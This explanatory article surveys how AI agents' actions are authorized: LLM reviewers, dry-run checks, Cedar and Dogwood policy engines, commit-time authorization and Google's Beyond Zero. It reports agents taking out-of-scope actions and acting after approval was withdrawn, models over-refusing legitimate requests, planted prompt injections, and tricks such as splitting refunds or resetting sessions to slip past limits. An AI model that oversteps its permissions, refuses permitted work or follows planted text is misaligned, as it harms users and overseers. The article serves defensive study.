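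The errors again suggest that the reviewer responds more to danger than to permission. When Ji and colleagues moved the tasks from a development setting to a production one, the miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the false-positive rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. The reviewer flagged more actions overall but was not much better at telling the user's jobs from a colleague's.

In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 tasks with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with a third coding agent, Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). They set Codex to require approval even for changes inside its sandbox. The reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code (54%), 78 of 84 in Codex (93%) and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%). But the reviewers may have been unable to tell that most of these actions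 were out of scope, because 132 of the 143 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything a tool had returned. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, while only the benchmark's answer key specified that the files had to be the user's own.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, such as the permitted owner and project, and had the reviewers assess the same recorded actions again.

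| Product | Out-of-scope actions | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked, original request | Legitimate actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 24 | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 84 | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 35 | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both types of error fell, which couldn't have happened just by making the reviewer stricter or more lenient. The acting models also improved. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

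The reviewers were partly at fault. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. One of its examples of what auto mode should block is almost exactly this situation, in which a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the closest match by name. Under that standard, missing information is a reason to refuse, but the reviewers mostly approved. The added sentences, however, came from the answer key, so they were guaranteed to be complete. Real users would have to know and write down their own limits, and nobody has yet shown how reliably they would do so.

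A better model does not make up for the missing sentence. Trębacz and colleagues report that more powerful models are better at detecting risk and discerning what users intend, but when Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's reviewer, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the model declined to do the second-stage review, which Claude Code treats as a block. In another set of tasks, Claude Code with this reviewer blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions, up from 23.

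The same reviewer also gave inconsistent results. Yang and colleagues showed Claude Code's usual reviewer model the agent's 24 out-of-scope actions three times, along with the original requests. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Some errors remained even when the limits were explicit. Those in Codex are easier to explain because its reviewer separately rates how well the user authorized an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually remarking that the action was reversible or small. It let these 16 through because they seemed unlikely to do much harm, despite their low authorization ratings. A line of ordinary code that blocks any action with a low authorization rating would have stopped all 16.

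### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Anthropic hides tool results from its reviewer, which in some cases makes out-of-scope actions harder to catch. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only an identification number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. Yang and colleagues tested several models as reviewers, using a common procedure. The reviewers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when given the stated limits without the tool results, and 4% when given both. Without stated limits, adding the tool results made no overall difference, because a job's owner is relevant only if the reviewer has been told that ownership matters.

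Anthropic now has the software collect selected facts for the reviewer, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the acting model's account of them. The software checks whether uncommitted work exists before a command that could discard it, and whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. Anthropic added such context after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate on those attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

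Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, take this further by running the command before anyone approves it. In their example, a developer asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes the usual command, "make clean", followed by "make". What "clean" deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes temporary files, and in another the source code and its history. A reviewer that reads only the text of the command can't tell the two cases apart, because the text is identical.

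The CAPER system saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, then runs the agent's command in the workspace with the network disconnected. It records what the command does and holds back the output. Software condenses the record into a report, typically under a kilobyte, that lists the files that changed, any secrets the command read and any connections it attempted. A reviewer model compares these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer approves, CAPER keeps the changes to the workspace. Otherwise it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

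Wu and colleagues compared CAPER with auto mode's own review inside Claude Code, using the same acting model and the same reviewer model both times. Of 682 development tasks with a hidden hazard, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode's review and 10.0% with CAPER in its place. Of 102 tasks in which a tool secretly destroyed a file, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode's review and 6.9% with CAPER. In the researchers' own agent software, CAPER's rates were 6.7% on the first set and 7.8% on the second.

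The second set was designed around harm that doesn't show in the command, which suits CAPER especially well. The comparison also ran auto mode's review on an OpenAI model, with a GLM model as the agent, so the figures describe Anthropic's procedure more than the product its customers use.

CAPER's reviewer model approved far more harmless actions when it had the report of observed effects than when it had to predict them. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin, with the same request and command but a tool that did nothing wrong. Without the report, the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of the twins, and 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When Wu and colleagues had the model predict the effects from the command and the files it mentioned, only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in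 harm, but the model still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

The method's designers acknowledge its limits. It covers only shell commands and can reverse only effects that stay inside the workspace. A program may behave differently the next time it runs. A model also still has to decide whether the observed effects are within what the user asked for, so a reviewer that misreads consent elsewhere can misread it here too.

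A trial run would add little for the shop's refund agent. The tool call already shows that $80 will go to a particular card, and restoring a saved copy of the system can't recover the payment, because it takes effect outside the system. The reviewer would still have to determine whether the shop owes this customer the money.

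## Policy engines that decide by fixed rules

A shop can avoid relying on any model's approval by having ordinary software make the decision. The agent holds no payment key. It sends each tool call to a gateway, a server between the agent and its tools, and the gateway forwards the details to a policy engine. The gateway passes the call to the payment system only if the engine returns "allow". If the engine returns "deny", no money moves, however strongly the model's output supported the customer's claim.

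AgentCore Policy, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, works this way. Companies write its rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source authorization language. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* tells developers to treat the model as untrusted, because nobody can predict its output and planted text can redirect it. The article also describes the drawbacks of other ways to control an agent. Hard-coding every workflow would remove most of the reason for using an agent, and asking a person to approve each step leads to the approval fatigue that Anthropic measured. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than a prompt, but they become hard to audit as the number of tools grows.

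### How a tool call becomes a decision

The gateway builds each request from a signed token and a tool call written by the model. The company's identity system issues the token, which names the caller and can list facts such as a role, and the model can't change it. In AWS's *Policy Overview*, the token supplies the principal, the tool's name becomes the action, the gateway is the resource, and the call's arguments, such as an order number and an amount, become values that a rule can test.

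Cedar has permit rules and forbid rules. The engine refuses any request that matches a forbid rule, even if the request also matches several permit rules. It allows any other request that matches at least one permit rule and refuses the rest, so an engine with no rules refuses everything. The order of the rules makes no difference. Adding a permit rule can only increase what the engine allows, and adding a forbid rule can only reduce it. An administrator can therefore stop all refunds in an emergency by adding one forbid rule, without studying the others.

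AgentCore also leaves a tool off the agent's list if the rules would always forbid its use. The gateway would block any call to that tool anyway, but leaving it off the list gives the model no reason to attempt one.

### A $500 limit in practice

Suppose the agent's token gives its role as "support", and the shop wants that role to issue refunds below $500. With the long identifiers shortened, the Cedar rule is:

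```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource == Gateway::"shop")
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The first condition checks that the token contains a role, the second compares that role with "support", and the third tests the amount in the tool call. With no other rules in force, the engine gives these answers:

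| Role in the token | Amount | Text in the "reason" argument | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| support | $200 | Arrived broken | Allow |
| support | $750 | Arrived broken | Deny |
| support | $750 | A manager has approved this refund | Deny |
| none | $200 | Arrived broken | Deny |

The $200 request from the support agent meets all three conditions. The first $750 request fails the third, so the permit rule doesn't apply and the engine refuses the request by default.

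In the third row, the customer has written that a manager approved the refund, and the model has treated the claim as true and copied it into the call. The gateway receives the claim and may log it, but the rule uses only the tool, the role and the amount. These are the same in the second and third rows, so the decision is the same too, and a longer or more convincing message would not change it.

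The shop needs a separate way to handle real approvals. It could add a permit rule with a higher limit for the role "manager", and the manager would send the request with their own token. The engine would rely on who signed in rather than on what someone wrote. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* uses a similar refund tool, with an optional "reason" that the rule ignores.

### Small refunds that add up

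The customer's message could still change what the model requests. If the customer writes that a manager approved $750, the model might request two refunds of $375, and the rule would allow both. Three refunds of $400 would also pass, costing the shop $1,200, because Cedar evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones.

AWS released a second language, Dogwood, in August 2026 to cover such sequences. Any valid Cedar rule also works in Dogwood, which adds conditions about what the agent has already done (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). A rule can require an earlier approval, count calls or keep a running total. The shop could forbid any refund that would put the total for the past 24 hours above $1,000. The first two $400 refunds bring the total to $800. The third would bring it to $1,200, so the forbid rule applies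 and overrides the permit rule.

Fixed rules are easy to get slightly wrong. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent sends three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when the engine checks each one, and all three go through. If the rule adds up requested transfers, the engine refuses the third.

The running total also covers only one session, and the software that calls the gateway determines when a session begins. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session, so such a limit isn't a security control against a determined caller. If the shop starts a new session for each chat, a customer could collect $400 in each of three chats. AWS's *Temporal policies* adds that changing one of these rules ends the open sessions, and the new sessions that replace them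 start with an empty history.

*Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, an AWS walkthrough that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted in August 2026, recommends keeping sessions narrow because AgentCore handles only one authorization request at a time per session. But a running total covers less in a narrower session. For a firm daily limit, the shop would do better to keep the total in the payment system.

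### Permission for one task

A rule based on roles gives the agent the same powers in every conversation. Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes a prototype that adds a limit specific to the current task. The prototype uses Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine that is not tied to any one cloud provider.

In Oracle's example, a user who may read and delete files asks an agent for this month's sales report. The prototype fixes that task, with a time limit, before the agent starts. It lets the agent read the report because doing so matches both the task and the company's OPA rules. It blocks the agent from deleting the report because deletion doesn't match the task, even though the user could have deleted the file directly. Reading another team's private report might count as "reading a report", but the OPA rules forbid it. Something still has to translate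 the user's request into permitted operations and files. If a language model does that, its interpretation determines which operations and files the task covers.

In *The Agent Access Model*, an August 2026 design from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock proposes that people write a template for each kind of task in advance. When a task starts, software takes the powers in the template, removes any that the person or service behind the task doesn't hold, and applies the data owner's limits. The remaining powers are the most the agent can use. Nothing it reads or writes during the task can expand them, and broader powers require a new task.

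An agent's powers can also shrink during a task. An agent may have legitimate reasons to read confidential records and to message a supplier, but if it can do both, it can leak the records. Under Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, an agent that reads protected data loses powers the policy listed in advance, and even a person can't restore them within the same task.

Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two company ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team. At first, the agent may also open support cases with the processor. The policy marks the report as protected, so when it arrives, the harness withholds it from the model. The harness and the network controls then withdraw the agent's access to the processor, and the model receives the report only after every control has confirmed the change.

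The agent then reads the ledgers, where an attacker has planted a note telling it to attach the full account history to a support case. The model tries to do so, but the harness blocks the call because the agent no longer has permission to make it. The network also blocks a direct connection to the same address. The agent can still post its summary, but only to the finance channel and in a fixed format with no free text.

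This architecture has no test results so far. Silverlock accepts that data can still leak through an approved destination that an attacker controls, and that a broad rule will also block harmless work. He also considers one common case unsolved. If Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not, an agent that serves them both in one channel could answer Bob using something it read for Alice. Limiting the agent to what both may see prevents that, but makes it less useful to Alice.

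### Approval that lapses before the action

An approval that was valid when the agent read it may no longer be valid by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose a manager approves a $750 refund, then withdraws the approval because the parcel turned up undamaged. If the payment is based on the agent's earlier reading, the money still goes out.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which the system that makes a change checks the authority for it in the same indivisible step. The paper examines 17 published, since-fixed security flaws in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, the product relied on an approval after the facts had changed. In one of these, a user approved a script, someone rewrote it, and the product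 ran the new version.

The payment system would need one complete justification to issue the refund. The manager's approval must still be in force, the facts it depended on must be unchanged, and any earlier steps must be complete. The request must match the approved order, amount and card exactly, and the process making the request must not have been cancelled.

All these conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket, and someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. Approval 4 covers version 8, but its owner has revoked it. A check that tests each condition separately could find a live approval (3) and an approval for the current version (4) and allow the change, although no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro's rule requires one justification to satisfy every condition.

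Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and, partway through, withdrew the approval or altered a fact it relied on, to see whether the models would notice unaided. The prompt permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In the runs below, nothing outside the model enforced this rule.

| Model | Unauthorized changes, no signal | With a notice | With a status tool available |
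|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter blocked the rest. The first column partly reflects missing information, since the models could discover only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools. But GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The newer models obeyed a withdrawal when someone told them about it. Of the five models, only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked the status tool.

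With commit-time authorization in place, no unauthorized change went through, but this was guaranteed because the same rule enforced the limits and scored the runs. The more informative result is that the check allowed every legitimate change in the runs where conditions stayed the same.

In a coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models fixed bugs and published the result to production after losing permission to do so. A check that tested only whether the code repository had changed allowed all 12 releases. The full check blocked the release in all 12 matching runs, and in 11 of them the agent then published to a test site for which it had separate permission, as instructed.

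Santos-Grueiro also tested LangChain, the agent framework from Mellafe Zuvic's audit, which can pause for a person's approval. LangChain doesn't check again when it resumes, and it made all 28 changes whose approval had lapsed in the meantime. The model had no turn between the approval lapsing and LangChain making the change, so better judgement on its part couldn't have helped.

When separate services hold the approval and the money, a payment can still go through after the manager has changed their mind. The approval service issues a single-use reservation with an expiry time, and the payment system accepts it until it expires.

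### What the guarantee depends on

A Cedar engine always gives the same answer to the same request under the same rules, and text can affect that answer only by changing a value that a rule uses. With Dogwood, the input also includes the recorded history. Claude Code's reviewer model, by comparison, sometimes changed its answer when given the same action again. A consistent answer can still be wrong, because its correctness depends on the paths, the rules and the facts.

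The engine controls only the calls that reach it. If a developer leaves a payment key where the agent can read it, the agent can bypass the engine and call the payment system directly. This would violate Anderson's requirement that the system invoke the check every time, which is why Silverlock adds network controls behind the harness.

The rules must also match what the company wants. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule meant to allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule only allows amounts below 500, so it refuses a refund of exactly $500.

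The walkthrough that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted contains more serious errors. It gives rules for an agent that trades for bank clients, including a $60,000 cap per session and a requirement for a recent price. As printed, five of these rules separately permit use of the same trading tool, and a trade needs to match only one of them. The rule about approving large trades permits any trade under $25,000, so trades below that amount can continue past the cap and on stale prices. The cap adds up the cost of price lookups, not trades. Another rule should suspend trading once the human advisor has been away for 15 minutes, but it permits trading only then. Automated analysis can catch contradictions between rules, but not every difference between a valid rule and what its author intended.

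A rule can also fail during evaluation, for instance because it refers to a role that the token lacks. The security guide for Cedar explains that the engine then ignores the rule. This is safe for a permit rule, but ignoring a forbid rule removes a prohibition.

Finally, the facts that a rule checks must be true. An example rule from AWS forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date, but it takes that date from the tool call. The model fills in the date, as it would a "damaged" field, so the date is only as reliable as the model's judgement. The $500 limit doesn't have this weakness, because the amount in the request is the amount the payment system pays.

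The shop could fix this by looking up the order date in its database instead. *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, another AWS article that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, explains that a developer's own code can add information to a request before the Cedar check.

A company can also weaken the guarantee deliberately. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a rule can use a score from a content filter, such as an estimate of whether a message is an attack. Rewording the message can change the score, so the text can influence any decision that depends on that score.

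### What enforcement costs

The check takes little time. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* reports that typical decisions take less than a millisecond. Compared with a simpler check, Santos-Grueiro's software added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

Integration takes more work, because someone has to describe each tool in terms that a rule can use and update the description when the tool changes. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the format of the data they return. Without a declared format, a rule cannot reliably pick out a particular field in a reply, such as a salary.

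Their own design, out-of-band policy enforcement, depends heavily on such descriptions because it checks replies as well as requests. The data's owner sets the maximum access, and rules for a particular agent can only narrow it. Software can restrict a query before it runs, then remove records, delete fields or mask text in the reply before the model reads it. An engine that can only allow or deny would have to release or withhold the whole reply.

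Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda tested this on 71 tasks with mock versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They ran 3,621 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and a smaller model from each family. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. With six data-handling rules in the prompt, agents failed in 57.6% of trials without enforcement and 0.2% with it. When the researchers gave each group of similar tasks equal weight, enforcement reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points. The prompt rules alone made the final answers reveal less protected data, but did little to keep that data from reaching the model.

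With enforcement, the share of trials in which the agent did what the user had asked fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Ten tasks that the policy was supposed to deny and two that it was supposed to hold for approval counted as failures, so the drop doesn't measure how often enforcement blocks legitimate work. Agents did what the user had asked in 71.7% of trials on the 54 tasks where software trimmed the request or the reply, and in 90.0% on the five tasks that passed through unchanged, but five tasks are too few to estimate a false-positive rate for ordinary work. The share of trials in which the agent completed permitted work without exposing anything rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

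Some information escaped even when the software worked correctly. In four of 1,065 trials with full enforcement, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, it searched on the hidden email field and used the number of matches to learn what the addresses contained. An integration fault also caused the mock database to mishandle a query that the software had narrowed in 116 trials, and in 65 of these the database applied a broader filter than the policy required. Excluding all 116 trials barely changed the overall result.

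Strict checks at the moment of action can also refuse work that nobody objects to. When Santos-Grueiro had 16 workers try to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the system refused the other 15. Each of those 15 had permission to change the version it had seen, but the first change had already replaced that version.

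## What fixed rules leave undecided, and how far a model can fill the gap

A policy engine can keep the shop's refunds below $500, but it can't tell whether a particular customer deserves $300. If its rule covers only damaged goods, it also refuses the customer whose undamaged kettle came with a foreign plug. People who want a model to decide access usually start from cases like these and argue in four steps:

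1. Nobody can write a rule for every situation an agent will meet.
2. Whether an action is authorized often depends on its purpose, or on what the user meant.
3. A language model can read both the situation and the purpose.
4. A language model should therefore decide.

Even if the first three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can read a situation and leave the decision to something else.

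### Situations that nobody listed

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent about to delete every ".tmp" file in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the project uses those files, and a list of forbidden operations doesn't include that information. The user also can't specify every permission before the task begins.

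Many cases of this kind need only a missing fact, not judgement. WorkOS's *Why deterministic policies break down for AI agents* (2026) discusses a rule that an agent may delete a document only if it belongs to the person the agent is acting for. A rule based on roles can't express that, but the document's owner is already recorded. Relationship-based access control stores such facts as links between people, organisations and documents, so the policy engine can look up the owner without using a model. Software could settle part of the ".tmp" case in the same way, by checking whether another program has the files open.

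A rule can also leave a blank for a value that nobody knows yet. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, and only the email names the payee. In *Trident*, an administrator writes a template in advance that permits one payment, up to a cap, to an account that the monitor fills in later. The administrator's overall policy limits the choice to three known vendors. If the user says "at most $2,500", the model can lower the cap to that amount, but it can't raise the cap or write its own template.

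WorkOS accepts that fixed rules don't settle every case. An action may satisfy every rule and still defeat the purpose of the task, two permitted actions may combine in a way nobody foresaw, or a customer's request may be unclear. The article says there are far fewer such cases than most people assume, but gives no count.

Access lists also can't decide cases that depend on which document caused the model to make a tool call. In some of the tests by Siu and colleagues, a memo contains a request for the agent to email a client's contact list to someone. A verified colleague wrote one version of the memo, and an unverified outsider wrote the other. The user, tool and file are the same in both cases, so an access list would treat them identically. Software can distinguish them only if it tracks where each piece of text came from and what it influenced.

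### Purpose and intent

The claim about purpose is true of ordinary workplaces. An employee who is allowed to open customer records to handle complaints is not allowed to open them to look up a neighbour, even though the database receives the same query either way.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) objects that intent can only be estimated. After a purchase, software can confirm whether it went over budget but not whether it was what the user wanted, because the evidence for that is in the user's mind. The paper therefore recommends reporting a pass or fail for the rules and a separate score for intent, openly labeled as uncertain. The objection goes a little too far, since a user who receives the wrong flight can usually say so, and it applies as much to a human reviewer as to a model. But it is a good reason not to treat a model's reading of intent as verified fact.

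Sometimes a model can't infer what the user wants because the user hasn't decided. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "Handle my travel" doesn't settle a spending limit or whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. A model can make a sensible guess, but it would then be setting the limit itself. The paper's remedy, like Oracle's prototype, turns the instruction into explicit limits that software can enforce.

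Other breaches of purpose can't be detected from any single action. Suppose the shop promises that customers' medical purchases won't affect their refunds. Detecting a breach requires comparing a refused refund with the outcome of the same claim from a customer who made no such purchases. Pandey (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, proves that a check that examines one action at a time and never raises a false alarm catches none of these breaches. The result holds whatever does the checking, so replacing the policy engine with a model wouldn't close this gap. To catch such breaches, the check must either compare runs, which none of the six guardrails in Pandey's survey does, or accept some false alarms.

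### Finding the facts before judging them

*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests whether agents can work out from a company's records whether a request is authorized. In one example, someone asks an agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient. The agent may pay, or open the recipient's confidential bank record, only if the company has verified the recipient. Each task has two versions with the same request, but the records show that the condition for authorization is met in only one of them. An agent passes the pair if it finishes the work in the authorized version and does no harm in the other. Opening a protected record counts as harm, even if the agent then correctly refuses to pay.

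The best of 11 model configurations passed 59.8% of pairs on 100 tasks. Zhao and Lin used trial runs with models to select these tasks and make them harder, so agents should do better on ordinary work. Across all the models, 78.3% of violations involved an agent opening a protected record too early, and only 9.3% involved an agent making the wrong decision after gathering enough evidence. The two Gemini 4 configurations opened records too early in about a third of the unauthorized cases but did no other serious harm. The two GPT-6.2 configurations rarely opened records too early, but they refused between 31.8% and 45.2% of legitimate requests.

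Zhao and Lin then told four models which checks to make, without revealing the results. On 12 separately written tasks involving protected records, success rates rose from 30.6–86.1%, depending on the model, to 97.2–100%. Models can evidently apply a condition to messy records once they know the condition. But someone had to name the checks, and according to the flexibility argument, nobody can name them all. Once the company has written down "verify the recipient before opening the bank record", a policy engine can enforce it.

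Enforcement can't correct a model that refuses too much, because it can only act on calls the model makes. Siu and colleagues calculated how their ten models would have scored if software had blocked every unauthorized call. With full information, the share of pairs passed would have risen only from 49% to 63%. The remaining failures came from authorized requests that the models didn't carry out.

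### Phone permissions

The most direct evidence for letting a model decide comes from *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, a study at ETH Zurich and Huawei. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) asked 307 smartphone users in the US and UK to write a short statement of their privacy preferences. The users then decided whether popular apps could access their camera, contacts, location and other resources. Some of the 111 tasks named only the app and the resource, while others also described what the user was doing when the request appeared. This produced 14,682 human decisions to compare with the models'.

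Six models that had not seen the privacy statements matched the majority's choice on 75% to 86% of tasks. All of them allowed the six requests that were plainly necessary for the user's task. Of six requests that were unnecessary or out of place, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, while most users refused four. Grok 3 and a DeepSeek model refused only three, because they sometimes accepted a plausible justification.

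A model can match the majority's decisions and still differ from the phone owner's. GPT-4o's decisions matched individual users' decisions 66.5% of the time, and 70.4% when it had their privacy statements. With the statements, the match rate ranged from 22% for one user to 100% for another. Some of the users with the lowest rates had written preferences that contradicted their own choices.

The model wasn't always wrong when it disagreed with a user. Groschupp and colleagues showed users a selection of GPT-4o's decisions with its reasons. In 611 cases, one had allowed the request and the other had refused it. On reflection, users preferred the model's choice in 49% of these cases, rejected it in 42% and were unsure in the rest. They accepted about 60% of the decisions that were stricter than their own, but only 27% of those that were more permissive. The researchers acknowledge that they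 can't tell whether the model's decisions were correct or its explanations were merely persuasive, so the 49% is not an accuracy rate.

The study also assumed that nobody was trying to deceive the model. An app could ask for more than it needed, but it couldn't plant instructions on the screen or falsely state in its description that it needed constant access to the user's location. Nothing stops customers who write to a shop from trying such deception. The two cases also differ in who has the right to decide. The phone's owner has that right, so it makes sense for a model to predict what the owner wants, but a customer's wish for a refund doesn't authorize it.

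To use the model cautiously, the researchers accepted its approvals only when it gave them 100% probability, accepted its refusals at 50% or more, and passed all other requests to the user. GPT-4o then settled 64% of requests. It never allowed anything the user had refused, but in 30% of its decisions it refused something the user had allowed. These thresholds may not work for other models. The researchers chose them using the same data they tested them on, and GPT-4.1's confidence was unrelated to how much users agreed with one another.

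### Google's Beyond Zero

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a paper Google released in May, proposes a similar use of context for a whole company. Google's previous design, BeyondCorp, checks the user and the device before it opens an application. Beyond Zero would check each action that an employee or agent takes on each piece of data.

Fixed rules provide a baseline. A reasoning engine on top of them assesses what the person is working on, how sensitive the data is and whether the behaviour is unusual. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as requiring the person to explain the request, touch a physical security key or get a manager's approval. If the risk seems serious, it can also withdraw some or all of the person's access until they pass a challenge or the security team clears them.

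A model can't reason at length about every action without slowing everyone down, so Google does much of the reasoning in advance. AI systems turn personnel records, project assignments and documents into short attributes, such as "works on accounts A, B and C" or "highly confidential". When a request arrives, software compares the stored attributes with policy. A slower system can then analyze a longer stretch of activity and intervene later.

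In the paper's main example, an agent called SalesGenie may read sales reports but tries to open a strategic planning document. BeyondCorp would let it through, because the agent and its user have valid credentials. Beyond Zero applies a policy that requires a matching work assignment for highly confidential data, and this user doesn't have one. The user must confirm that they intended the request and then get approval from the team that owns the data. When the user fails both challenges and the slower analysis finds signs of data theft, the system cuts off access.

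In this example the engine only adds restrictions, but Valente and Zalewski expect that a mature version could also remove some. For example, someone who appears at the usual hour in the usual place might no longer have to touch a security key. If the engine had added that challenge, dropping it would only restore what the fixed rules already permit, and the engine could still only veto. If a fixed rule requires the touch, the engine's judgement would be enough to let the action proceed without a condition that the rules impose. The paper doesn't specify which kind of challenge it means, but it describes each person's access as growing and shrinking with the task, which suggests more than a veto.

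A model can also relax access in a less obvious way, through the stored attributes. The rule about highly confidential data applied to SalesGenie only because an AI system had given the plan that label. If the system had labelled the plan an ordinary sales report, the rule would not have applied. The Agent Access Model, which also checks every action, leaves less room for this because what an agent has touched can only reduce its powers, but this safeguard also depends on someone labelling the data correctly.

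There is little evidence yet on how well Beyond Zero works. Adkins and Ramamoorthy report in *Going Beyond Zero* (2026) that early internal prototypes and deployments at Google are better at detecting misuse, but they give no figures. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026) quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who calls the paper aspirational and notes that Google has not built every component. Other critics in the same article object to access control that gives unpredictable answers. Computing attributes in advance partly meets that objection, because the fast check gives the same answer to the same request until an attribute changes.

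### A model that can only refuse

Several designs let a model use context but prevent it from expanding access. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a system by Zhu and Wang that treats the user's stated intent as a temporary policy, which can reduce what the agent's credential permits but never add to it. Progent, another system for restricting agents, lets its policy change during a task. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that a solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, compares each new version with the old one. A narrower policy takes effect automatically, but a broader one needs approval.

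A model can still do damage under these arrangements by vetoing legitimate requests. If it vetoes as many as the models in the enterprise tests refused, staff will look for a way around it, and the shop will need someone to hear appeals.

A veto also provides only half of the promised flexibility. The model can block a refund that the rules permit but that makes no sense, but it can't grant a refund to the customer with the kettle, because the rules forbid it and a veto can't override them.

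The shop could get round this by permitting any refund below $500, for any reason, and relying on the model to veto the undeserved ones. The customer with the kettle would then get the money. But the model would have the final say in practice, as it would with a payment key that permits every refund, although the fixed rule would still keep each loss below $500. The protection from a veto-only design therefore depends on how much the rules block on their own.

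### Facts that a model supplies

A model can also make the decision when the software around it appears to. *PolicyGuide* (2026) blocks every tool that changes data until the policy's conditions for using that tool are met, but a model judges whether they are met, and the software allows the call once the model authorizes it. The model is instructed to rely only on facts that a tool has confirmed, plus the user's consent where the policy requires it, which is sensible but is only an instruction in a prompt.

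The refund rule that depends on a "damaged" field is in a similar position when a model fills in the field. *VEPA* (2026) states this limit for its own rule-based guardrail, whose decisions are deterministic "conditioned on a fixed parsed event". That guarantee of determinism applies only after something has turned the situation into fields. If a model classifies the same complaint as "damaged" on Monday and "unwanted" on Tuesday, the engine will approve the refund on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday.

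As with the order date, the remedy is to take the fact from a record. *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this with rules that read structured data, such as an order's status, and it doesn't accept text in a tool's output as evidence. It also guards against missing data. Suppose a rule permits a refund unless the order is marked "final sale". If the record is missing, a carelessly written program could treat the order as unmarked and pay the refund. *LEANGUARD* treats the missing record as an error and refuses the refund.

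Some facts have no such source, including which text led the agent to act. For these, *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the questions a model may answer. When an agent proposes a tool call, ActGov first collects facts that software can read directly, such as which tool the agent chose and whether an earlier approval is outstanding. A model then supplies other facts by choosing from a fixed set of answers, for example whether an account number came from the user or from untrusted text. Ordinary logic combines these facts, and fixed rules decide whether the call goes ahead.

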